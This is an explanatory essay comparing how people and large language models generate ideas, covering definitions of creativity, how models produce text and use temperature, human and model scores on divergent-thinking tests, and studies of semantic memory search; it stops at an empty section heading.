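# How people and language models come up with new ideas, and what the differences mean for using AI as a creative partner

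## What counts as creative, and how does a language model write?

Creativity is the ability to produce ideas that are both new and worth having. Psychologists have mostly studied it in people, but large language models, computer programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, now also draft stories, suggest products and propose experiments. *Creativity*, an encyclopedia entry on the psychology of the subject (Benedek, 2026), reports that AI performs well on tests of creative thinking. However, we can't tell from a good score how an idea came about. A person looking for a new use for a brick searches their memory, rejects the dull answers and perhaps imagines holding the brick, while a language model calculates which fragment of text should come next. Whether these are versions of one process or different processes depends on how minds and machines work,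 and also on what people mean by "creative" and "different".

### New, useful, and new to whom

Cognitive scientists usually define a creative outcome as one that is both novel and effective. Benedek defines novelty as how uncommon, different or surprising a solution is, and effectiveness as whether it suits the task or people value it. Novelty alone isn't enough, because a random string of letters is new but worthless. Kant made a similar point in 1790 when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Effectiveness is meant broadly, and in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also counts the interesting, the beautiful and the simple as valuable. Standards for both novelty and effectiveness vary with time, culture and the person judging.

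Whether an idea is new also depends on whose earlier ideas it is compared with. Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if nobody in history has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023), Newton's calculus would count as creative even if Leibniz got there before him, because Newton did not copy it.

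Boden adds that we might judge the girl differently if an adult had been mentioning sleep, knitting and sleeves. A language model raises a similar problem, because its training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth* and a great deal of commentary on it. For a model, "new to its maker" has to mean something like "absent from the training text, and not a trivial variation on anything in it", and outsiders can rarely search that text to check.

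### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden also sorts creative thinking by how the new idea arises. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Macbeth does this when he says sleep "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care," comparing the way sleep mends a worried mind to the way a knitter mends a torn sleeve. Exploratory creativity searches an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds something its rules already allowed. For example, English grammar had always permitted the seven adjectives Dickens piled onto Scrooge ("squeezing, wrenching, grasping" and so on). Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. The chemist August Kekulé dropped the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

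Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry. Even a small rule change permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is big enough to count as transforming. Disputes about whether a model has ever transformed a field depend partly on that judgement.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, although it is the easiest for people. Any program could pair two stored concepts, but programs struggled to find pairs that anyone would care about because they lacked an ordinary adult's store of associations. One of the best systems of the time, the joke generator JAPE, drew on a network of some 30,000 units and produced puns such as "low-comotive" for a depressed train. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), according to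 *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020). A shortage of associations is no longer the obvious obstacle, but telling good combinations from bad may still be difficult.

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) divide combination into association, analogy and blending. Association links remote ideas through intermediate ones, as when the violin connects Einstein to Mozart. Analogy applies the relations in one domain to another, as in "the immune system is to the body as national defence is to the nation". Blending fuses two concepts into a third with properties of its own, as when organism and machine are combined into the cyborg.

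### Product and process

The standard definition of creativity applies to products, so anything that makes novel and useful things counts as creative, however it does so. Many philosophers find that too generous. Berys Gaut's counterexample is a studio visitor who knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful picture. Few people would call the visitor creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) describes "process-first" views, which conclude from such cases that creativity requires a particular kind of process. The proposed requirements include imagination, curiosity, emotion and, above all, conscious intention. The paper itself rejects the intention requirement. On its account, calling something creative means inferring that it has an underlying ability, a way of being organised that could produce novel, valuable and surprising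 things. That would presumably still exclude the visitor, who is unlikely to make another beautiful picture by accident.

Psychologists have tried to define the creative process directly. *The Process Definition of Creativity* (2024) defines it as "internal attention constrained by a generative goal", meaning thinking that works on one's own mental representations to produce something not already stored in memory. In Benedek's more detailed account of how people come up with ideas, a person searches semantic memory (general knowledge) and episodic memory (recollections of particular events), recombines what they find, and checks the candidates for novelty and effectiveness, while monitoring whether the search is making progress.

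Very different processes can produce the same result, as Griffiths illustrates with the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have used computers to show that any scramble can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and a machine can look up the shortest solution in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side before turning to the rest. Someone who saw only the solved cubes could not tell which solver had used the table.

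Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by slotting the user's own words into templates. Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not a person. Equal ratings for originality don't establish even weak equivalence, since two ideas can get the same score and have nothing in common.

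Researchers infer the procedure behind an answer from which problems take longer, what mistakes occur, and what intermediate steps appear. For example, when people misremember letters they have just seen, they often confuse letters that sound alike, which suggests that short-term memory stores the sounds and not the shapes. The same approach works for ideas. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) found that people and models borrow different things from the same source of inspiration, a difference that originality scores alone would not have shown.

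### What would make a difference "in kind"

The claim that humans and language models differ in kind can mean at least three things, and evidence that it is true in one sense is often poor evidence that it is true in another. In the strictest sense, they differ in kind if different operations produce their ideas, as with the cube solver and the lookup table. Differences in speed, scale or quality are not enough.

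People and language models are most usefully compared at the level of steps such as searching memory, following a cue or matching the parts of an analogy, which leave traces that an experiment can detect. A description at the level of neurons and computing techniques guarantees a difference, because no language model is made of neurons, and *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) points out that some of the techniques behind these models have no clear counterpart in the brain. A description as broad as "recombining what they know" hides every difference.

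A difference in kind can also mean a missing component. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the distinction between human and artificial participants in a conversation is "not one of degree but of kind", because human intelligence grows out of a body, a social life and shared norms, whereas a model has no stake in the exchange and no accountability for its output. This may well be true without affecting how ideas are produced. The argument would also have to show that the missing component helps people come up with ideas, so that its absence changes which ideas appear. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposing view and cautions that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum and vary among people too, so a gap in performance does not prove that a capacity is missing.

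The remaining possibility is that people and models perform much the same operations under different limits. Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive in human thought to three constraints: short lives, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy one brain's contents to another. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, whereas GPT-3's training text would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud without a pause. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a paper on strategic games, contrasts human limits such as working memory, emotion, time pressure and attention with a model's limits of computing budget, context length and training data, and describes the two sets of limits as different in kind.

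A different limit on capacity is strictly a difference of degree, but it can lead to a different procedure. People solve the cube through subgoals, for example, because they cannot hold the table in their heads.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. This loop produces an essay or a list of fifty uses for a brick one token at a time.

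The probabilities come from training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that in pretraining the model repeatedly predicts the next token over a very large body of text. After each prediction it receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the average penalty. Lin stresses that the resulting model approximates how language tends to continue in any given setting, rather than storing a table of canned sentences. Whatever the model has learned about bricks is in those weights, and "retrieval" for a model means drawing on them, much as a person draws on memory. The weights stay fixed while the model writes.

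A base model, which has only been pretrained, does little besides continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then commonly reward it for outputs that people prefer. Both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training can't be removed like a filter, as Lin stresses. Researchers can, however, compare the instruction-tuned model with a saved copy of the base model to find out which habits came from the pretraining text and which from the later training.

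The context is everything the model can use at a given moment apart from its weights: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, any documents, and the model's own output so far. Lin likens it to working memory. Because the model's output joins the context, the first idea on a list becomes part of the input for the second. Recent reasoning models make use of this by writing long intermediate workings into the context before they answer.

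In a single step, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and reworks these lists through many successive layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention. For every position in the text, attention gives the available positions weights that add up to one, and blends in information from each according to its weight. In "she had to hold the door open and all she could find was a brick, so", the final position can draw heavily on "door" and "brick" and largely ignore the words between them. This kind of attention is arithmetic, and has little in common with the "internal attention" in the process definition of creativity except the name. Researchers can record all of a model's activations, or change some midway, which is called steering, and see how the text changes. Nobody can do this to a human brain with nearly the same precision.

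### Temperature

The last layer gives each candidate token a raw score, z. A standard formula converts scores into probabilities, with a setting T, the temperature, that the user or developer chooses:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose the text so far is "A brick makes a good" and only three tokens can come next: "doorstop" with a score of 4, "bookend" with 2 and "drum" with 1. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At T = 2 the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0.5 before the exponential, and the probabilities become about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The chance of drawing "drum" therefore rises from about one in 24 to one in seven. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 has the opposite effect, raising the probability of "doorstop" to about 0.98.

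Small shifts add up over a sentence. If ten tokens in a row had these same scores, the model would pick the top-scoring token all ten times in about 18 per cent of runs at T = 1, and in about 1 per cent at T = 2. But temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and raising it increases the probability of unlikely tokens by the same rule whether they are apt or absurd. It therefore adds variety without favouring the better of the odd continuations.

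Lin rejects the slogan that a language model is "the average of the internet", because the distribution a model learns is different from any particular sample drawn from it. Lin argues that much of the familiar bland assistant voice comes from product choices such as low temperatures and long, cautious standing instructions. The distinction also matters for experiments, because one answer from a model is only one sample. A researcher can reset the model to exactly the same state and draw a thousand more, which is impossible with a person who has already thought of the doorstop.

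## What do creativity tests show about people and models?

Most comparisons of people and models use tests that psychologists wrote for people. The Alternative Uses Test and the Divergent Association Task measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that satisfies several clues.

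### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses Test, a person lists uncommon uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers usually look at fluency (how many uses), flexibility (how many categories they fall into), originality and elaboration (how much detail). Someone who offers "build a house", "build a wall", "use it as a paperweight" and "grind it up for red paint" has given four uses in three categories. Raters would probably give the house the lowest mark for originality and the paint the highest. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, point out that these ratings are subjective. The test also uses only a handful of objects, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them.

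In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person writes ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, avoiding proper nouns and technical terms. A program then looks up each noun in a word embedding, a table that gives every word a long list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The usual table is called GloVe. The program compares two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and near 0 if the words have little to do with each other. The score is the average distance across all pairs:

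DAT = 100 × average of (1 − cos(word i, word j))

Most researchers score only the first seven valid nouns, which make 21 pairs, so one or two misspelled words don't matter. In a smaller example with invented similarities, a person writes cat, dog and justice. Cat and dog have a similarity of 0.8, cat and justice 0.1, and dog and justice 0.2. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is their average times 100, or 63. If the person writes volcano instead of dog, and volcano has a similarity of 0.1 to cat and 0.2 to justice, the score rises to 87. The score does not measure usefulness, the other half of the usual definition of creativity.

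In the Remote Associates Test, people look for one word that goes with three others. For cream, skate and water, the answer is ice. In *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* (2026), participants had 15 seconds for each of eight such problems and scored one point for each correct answer. The test comes from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's theory that creative people reach remote associations more easily. Schapiro and colleagues repeat an old objection that a test of free association shouldn't have one correct answer.

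### Average scores and the best scores

Early comparisons suggested that models did better against the average person than against the best people. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots on the Alternative Uses Test. The chatbots scored higher on average, partly because people gave some poor answers, but the best human ideas were as good as the chatbots' or better. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) when it always chose the most likely next token.

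Two later comparisons are much larger. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people with those of 500 lists from each model, starting a new conversation for every list. The people all came from English-speaking countries, and the researchers balanced them by age and sex. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro did about as well as people. Among a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top-scoring half of people. Every model scored lower when the researchers simply asked for a list of ten words, which shows that the models were responding to the test's instructions.

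The comparison with the top half of people is a little unfair to the models. The researchers picked that half by its scores on the same test, so it includes people who happened to write a good list that day. They did not pick the best half of each model's lists.

The spread of scores in the other large comparison avoids this problem. *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared lists from about 10,000 people with some 200,000 lists from models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), which interviewed two of the researchers, people and models both averaged about 79. Human scores ran from around 35 to 95 and model scores only from 70 to 85, so the best and worst lists both came from people. Telling a model to answer as Leonardo da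 Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs lowered its score.

These results depend on which people the models are compared with. The average human score was 76.95 in Hubert, Awa and Zabelina's *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (2024), about 79 in Wang and colleagues' study, and 80.86 in Zhuo and colleagues' data on 26,585 people, where all ten words were scored. That four-point range is as large as many of the reported gaps between people and models. GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people in Chen and Ding's study but only 72 per cent in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, even at the temperature that gave its highest average score. One likely reason is that the 100,000 people in the second study took the test on the DAT's own website after reading about it or hearing of it from friends, and people who seek out a creativity test may well be better at it than most.

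The number of answers also matters on the Alternative Uses Test. A model can list fifty uses for a brick in seconds, and the best of fifty ideas will usually be more original than the best of five. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that models beat the average person in most comparisons, by half a standard deviation to more than two and a half. When researchers limited a model in advance to as many answers as people gave, its lead in originality was only moderate. Huang, Liu and Yang also warn that models may have seen these old tests in their training text, which would inflate their scores.

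### How newer models score

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest set of recent scores, based on 120 DAT lists from each of 55 instruction-tuned models and the same models' answers to 30 Remote Associates problems. The human DAT average used for comparison is 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Some of the results are below.

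| Model | DAT score | Remote Associates problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 33% |
| o3-mini | 76.4 | 70% |

GPT-5.4's average is about two standard deviations above the human one. If human scores followed a bell curve, which they do only loosely, its typical list would rank in roughly the top 2 per cent of people, or the top 5 per cent using the human scores of Zhuo and colleagues. On these figures, the finding that no model matches the top half of people is out of date. But the prompt for the models left out the standard rule against specialised vocabulary, and GPT-5.4 used "quasar" more than any other word, so its real lead over people is probably smaller than the measured one.

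OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Schapiro and colleagues included both in KOMBINE, a benchmark of combining unrelated concepts. The 75 human participants scored below nearly every model.

Progress has been uneven, though. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models on the DAT and the Alternative Uses Test and found no evidence that models had become more creative over time. Zhuo and colleagues compared 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and found that larger ones did better on the DAT but that the gains shrank with size. (They had to estimate the size of the closed models.)

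Haipeng Shen, one of Wang's co-researchers, told HKU Bulletin that equal averages make sense because models learn from human data. I don't think that follows, since the models in the table all learned from human text and their scores range from 76 to 92.

### Do the scores predict creative work?

A creativity test score matters mainly if it predicts how well a model does at creative work. Schapiro and colleagues checked this by comparing models' test scores with their results on seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks cover creative writing, and two cover output diversity, meaning whether a model gives different answers when someone repeats an open-ended prompt. The others cover combining unrelated ideas and proposing scientific ones. The researchers calculated the correlation between each test and each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They then removed the part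 of each benchmark result that MMLU-Pro, a general exam, already predicted, because strong models tend to be good at everything and a test that only identifies strong models doesn't measure creativity.

The DAT was the best predictor, but only of writing. Its correlations with the three writing benchmarks were 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and they remained at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after the adjustment for general ability. The Remote Associates Test had similar correlations at first (0.62, 0.44 and 0.51), but they fell to between 0.08 and 0.28 after the adjustment, too low to distinguish from chance. For models, it seems to measure mostly general ability. None of the tests predicted output diversity, and none predicted the quality of scientific ideas after the adjustment. However, the science comparison included only about 20 models, so it was too small to detect anything but a strong relationship.

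The result for writing is also weaker than it looks. The researchers averaged DAT scores from three embeddings, but with GloVe alone, the embedding used to score people, only one of the three adjusted correlations was statistically significant. Two of the three writing benchmarks use language models as judges, so DAT scores may partly predict which texts models rate highly.

Schapiro and colleagues call the overall pattern "jagged" creativity. A model can have point creativity, their term for the ability to write one list of words far apart in meaning, without distributional creativity, the ability to write a different list each time. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40. A model can score well without repeating itself this much. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th of the 55 models and used its most common word in only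 7 of 40 lists.

In data from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, the word people used most often, "car", appeared in only 1.4 per cent of lists. Those lists came from 100,000 different people, whereas the 40 lists came from one model that started afresh each time, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows how often one person would write "car" if we could wipe their memory between attempts. Even so, asking one model forty times gives less variety than asking forty people.

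### Are the tests any better for people?

Defenders of these comparisons can fairly reply that the tests are imperfect for people too. In the evidence Schapiro and colleagues review, people's scores on the DAT correlate with their scores on the Alternative Uses Test at about 0.32 to 0.51. Two meta-analyses in the review found that Alternative Uses Test scores correlate with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only 0.17 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation. The DAT appears to be a better guide to how well a model writes than the Alternative Uses Test is to what a person will achieve.

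These figures aren't really comparable. The models ranged from one with a billion parameters to some of the strongest available in early 2026, and most tests predict better when the test-takers differ that much. People's lifetime achievements also depend on training, money and luck, whereas a writing benchmark requires only a response to a prompt.

A test that works poorly for people is also a poor basis for comparing them with models. We can conclude that a model with a score of 85 is more creative than a person with 80 only if the score means the same thing for both. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of digit span, a test in which people repeat back a string of numbers. It is a reasonable measure of human working memory, but a computer's perfect score would not be evidence of its intelligence.

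The DAT may have a similar problem, because people can learn to get around part of what makes it hard. Brian Uzzi, who also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, told Kellogg Insight in *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) that someone who has just thought of "cat" tends to think next of "dog" or "lion". He found that people's scores rose sharply if they first chose ten broad categories, such as science, business and art, and then took one word from each. This trick seems unlikely to make anyone a better novelist.

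### What the score leaves out

Even a program with no creativity at all can do well on the DAT. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short one that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000 and keeps adding whichever noun is farthest, on average, from those already chosen. It averaged 94.1, well above both people and models.

Language models don't necessarily work this way. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to the distances that the scoring program uses. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model might score highly because it memorised a list of unrelated words, learned something like the scoring program during training, or has a general ability to make distant associations. Only the general ability should carry over to other creative work.

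The scores don't show which of these is right, but other features of the answers sometimes do. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B averaged 84.0 at a temperature of 1, and the base version averaged 82.0. Across 40 lists of ten words, however, the base model used 341 different words and the instruction-tuned model used 13. The instruction-tuned model was evidently repeating nearly the same list every time.

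Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that models have human-like creative mechanisms, but test scores can't show whether they do. Human scores run from 35 to 95, and nobody takes that to mean that people at the two ends think in fundamentally different ways. A gap between the scores of people and models isn't evidence of a fundamental difference either.

The DAT score is an average over all pairs of the seven words, so it also doesn't reflect their order or how long they took to write. The order of the words, and the points where the writer jumps from one topic to another, are better clues than the score to how people and models search what they know.

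## How do people and models search what they know?

Psychologists have long studied how people search their memory by asking them to say what a word brings to mind or to name as many animals as they can. The resulting lists contain traces of the search, such as runs of related items and sudden changes of topic. Researchers now give language models the same tasks. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, they can also examine the activations while the model writes.

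### Associations and networks

The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, whose theory lies behind the Remote Associates Test, thought that people differ in how they rank their associations to a word. In his theory, creative people have "flat" hierarchies, with a broad range of associations, and less creative people have "steep" ones, dominated by a few common answers (Kenett, Anaki and Faust, 2014, *Investigating the structure of semantic networks in low and high creative persons*). The invented numbers below show how likely two people might be to give each response to the word "table".

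| Response to "table" | Steep hierarchy | Flat hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 70% | 30% |
| cloth | 15% | 20% |
| leg | 8% | 18% |
| dinner | 4% | 15% |
| chess | 2% | 12% |
| treaty | 1% | 5% |

In ten independent attempts, the person with the steep hierarchy would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching "treaty" at least once, and the person with the flat hierarchy about a 40 per cent chance. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities in a similar way, but temperature is a setting, while the flatness Mednick described is part of a person's memory.

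Whereas a hierarchy covers the associations of a single word, a semantic network covers many words, with a node for each concept and a link between any two that people associate. According to the theory of spreading activation, thinking of one concept activates its neighbours, and then their neighbours more weakly. For example, "table" might strongly activate "chair", weakly activate "office" through "chair", and barely activate "salary".

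Kenett and colleagues used creativity tests to sort people into more and less creative groups, then built a word network for each group from its free associations. According to *Revealing the Role of Divergent Thinking and Fluid Intelligence*, the task used 96 words, and the method linked two words if people gave overlapping answers to them. For instance, it would link "doctor" and "nurse" if both made people think of hospitals.

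Researchers usually describe such a network with three numbers. Path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two concepts. If "dog" links to "wolf", "wolf" to "forest" and "forest" to "owl", the route from dog to owl has three links. The clustering coefficient measures how often a concept's neighbours also link to each other, as "cat" and "rabbit" might if both link to "dog". Modularity measures how strongly the network splits into communities with many links inside them and few between them. The more creative group's network had shorter paths, more clustering and lower modularity, which should make it easier to reach a remote idea.

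A simulation gives some support to that interpretation. Ahmed and Baten (2026), in *From semantic memory to collective creativity*, generated 500 artificial networks that differed in modularity and ran the same random walk on each, following random links from node to node. The walks tended to visit fewer different concepts on more modular networks, with a correlation of −0.90. If human searches are something like random walks, the structure of a memory can therefore affect what a search finds even when the search process stays the same.

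The evidence from people is mixed. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, split 81 psychology students into halves by the originality of their ideas. The differences were in the expected direction but small, with an average path of 3.33 links in the more original half and 3.43 in the other. *Evidence against a relation between bilingualism and creativity* reports no relation between network structure and creativity among 92 people. Their creativity scores correlated at 0.11 with path length, 0.004 with clustering and 0.12 with modularity, and the data were roughly four to eight times as likely if there was no relation as if there was one. One possible reason for the conflict is that an individual's network is harder to estimate than a group's.

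A rival account attributes differences between people to how they search their memory, regardless of how it is organized. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) describes the traditional version, in which a person's executive control tracks whether a line of search is still producing words and starts a new one when it stops. Domanti and colleagues mention a related theory in which two groups with equivalent memory networks can still differ in creativity, because one moves through its network faster or accepts weaker candidates.

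Brian Uzzi's method of choosing broad categories before words raised people's scores on the Divergent Association Task. Their store of associations can't have changed much in the minute it took to explain the method, so the result is good evidence that control matters. It doesn't show that control explains why some people are more creative without such advice.

### Foraging for animals

When people name animals, they tend to do it in clusters, perhaps several pets, then some farm animals, then a few savanna animals. They pause longer between clusters than within them. In 2012 the psychologists Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd proposed that people search memory the way animals search for food that grows in patches.

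A bird in a berry bush finds the easy berries first, so each further berry takes longer to find. According to the marginal value theorem from ecology, the best time to leave is when the bird's rate of finding berries in that bush drops to its average for the whole trip, including the time spent flying between bushes. Suppose someone listing animals from memory averages one every four seconds, including long pauses. The first four pets take one, one, two and three seconds. If the next pet will probably take five, then by the same rule it is time to move on to another group of animals.

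Hills and colleagues had lists of animals from 141 people, according to Moore's (2025) undergraduate review, *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*. Scientific American's *Memory Foraging* reports that a computer program found the jumps in these lists by looking for an unlikely pair of neighbouring words followed by a much likelier pair, and that human judges confirmed the program's placement of the jumps. Most participants jumped when the foraging model predicted, and those whose jumps matched its predictions most closely named the most animals.

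However, a much simpler process can produce the same pattern. In *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) simulated a random walk on a network built from people's word associations. Their walker follows links at random and has no rule for when to leave a group of related animals. It still produces clusters, because most of the links from "dog" lead to other pets. It also produces something like pauses. If the simulation records only the first visit to each animal, a walker that moves back and forth between "dog" and "cat" uses up steps without adding to the list until it happens to leave the group.

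Hills and colleagues replied that people had already done the searching when they gave the word associations, so the network had part of the search built in. Moore tried to avoid this problem by using text embeddings of 550 animals instead. A random walk reproduced the human pattern, but only after Moore added a descriptive sentence to each animal's name. The problem remains, because the descriptions also group the animals.

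Brain imaging offers some evidence that a switch is a distinct event. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, summarise studies in which the hippocampus and part of the cerebellum became more active when people switched, and in which this activity rose steadily the longer a person stayed in one cluster. The steady rise fits a growing pressure to leave, but it could also reflect the effort of finding another farm animal, an effort that a random walk would also predict.

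The dispute is a reason for caution when comparing people with models, because two searches can produce equally clustered lists even if only one involves a decision to switch clusters.

### How a model makes a list from its weights

When a language model names animals, it computes each one from its weights and the text so far. Its knowledge is spread across billions of these weights, with no list of animals to scan and no entry for "badger" that a program could open.

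In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) worked out how two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, list several answers to a question without repeating any. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They then converted each layer's output into scores for words to see which answers the layer promoted or suppressed.

Suppose the task is to name cities in Japan, and the model has already written Tokyo and Osaka. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Japan to the position where the next word will go. The other main part of each layer, which works on one position at a time, then raises the scores of all likely answers, including Tokyo and Osaka. In the last few layers, attention identifies the two earlier answers and lowers their scores, which leaves an answer such as Kyoto with the highest score. The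 model repeats this process for every answer.

To check that these parts of the text mattered, Yan and Jia scrambled the activations for either the country or the earlier answers, then restored selected pieces. Restoring the most important pieces raised the probability of the original answer by around 0.55. The evidence covers only three-answer lists with no wrong answers, which made up about 70 per cent of the lists of cities but at most 15 per cent of the lists of songs and films.

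The cycle resembles spreading activation in that a single cue activates many related answers at once, but the model avoids repeats in a less human way. Someone naming animals has to remember which ones they have already said, which Paris-Colombo and colleagues describe as a task for working memory. The model has its earlier answers word for word in its context, and attention can reach all of them at every step.

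### How the lists compare

People's and models' lists look similar. Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, compared 681 lists of animals from people with 2,285 from four Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. To vary the models' lists, they began each one with the first animal from a human list. They measured how often lists moved from each category of animal to each other category, and the human and model figures correlated at 0.70. But people changed category at 55 per cent of the steps and models at 40 per cent.

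Other studies have also found that models stay in a category longer than people do. For *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), Nath, Dayan and Stevenson gave 220 students and eight models the same three tasks: naming animals, and finding creative uses for a brick and for a paperclip. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, are now several generations old. The researchers counted a "jump" when an answer was in a new category and was also not very similar in meaning to the previous answer.

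Nath and colleagues called a sequence of answers with few jumps persistent and one with many jumps flexible. A persistent sequence of uses for a brick might be breaking a window, breaking a lock, then cracking nuts. A flexible one might go from a doll's house to an exercise weight to a coaster. Models jumped about as often as people on the two creative tasks, but were much more persistent when naming animals. The researchers had to drop two of the eight models from the animal task because those models listed animals in alphabetical order. People can do that too, but searching alphabetically is different from following associations.

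People also behaved more consistently than models across the two creative tasks. The correlation between the number of jumps made for the brick and the number made for the paperclip was 0.42 in people and 0.22 in models. In people, persistent and flexible sequences were about equally original, which fits earlier evidence that a deep search of a few categories can work as well as a broad search of many. In models, flexible sequences were more original than persistent ones.

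This result may have a simpler explanation than a difference in how creativity works. The eight models differed in size and training as well as in how often they jumped, so the better models may have both jumped more and written more original ideas. Testing several versions of one model that differed only in flexibility would be more informative.

Paris-Colombo and colleagues compared the animal lists of 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used embeddings to measure how far each new animal moved the list in meaning (the step size), how predictable the pattern of long and short steps was, and how widely the whole list spread around its centre. People took larger steps in a less predictable pattern, and their lists spread more widely. The researchers had expected the models to take larger steps.

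They also ran the models at eight temperatures, from 0 to 1. Some settings matched people on one of the measures, as Claude did for step size at 0.75 and 0.9, but no setting matched them on all three. GPT-4o's lists were too narrow at every temperature. The prompts may have contributed to this. To get more varied lists, the researchers told the models to answer as people in 30 different occupations and to keep every answer in character. A model playing a vet or a farmer might well stick to a narrower set of animals than a student answering without a role.

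Still, these three studies used different models, prompts and ways of detecting a switch, and all found that models switched categories less than people when naming animals. A plausible reason is that models lack people's incentive to switch. By the marginal value theorem, a person with limited time should move on when the next pet is slow to come to mind. A model doesn't slow down within a category, and none of these tasks put it under time pressure, so it loses nothing by naming farm animals until few are left.

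### What a model's semantic network measures

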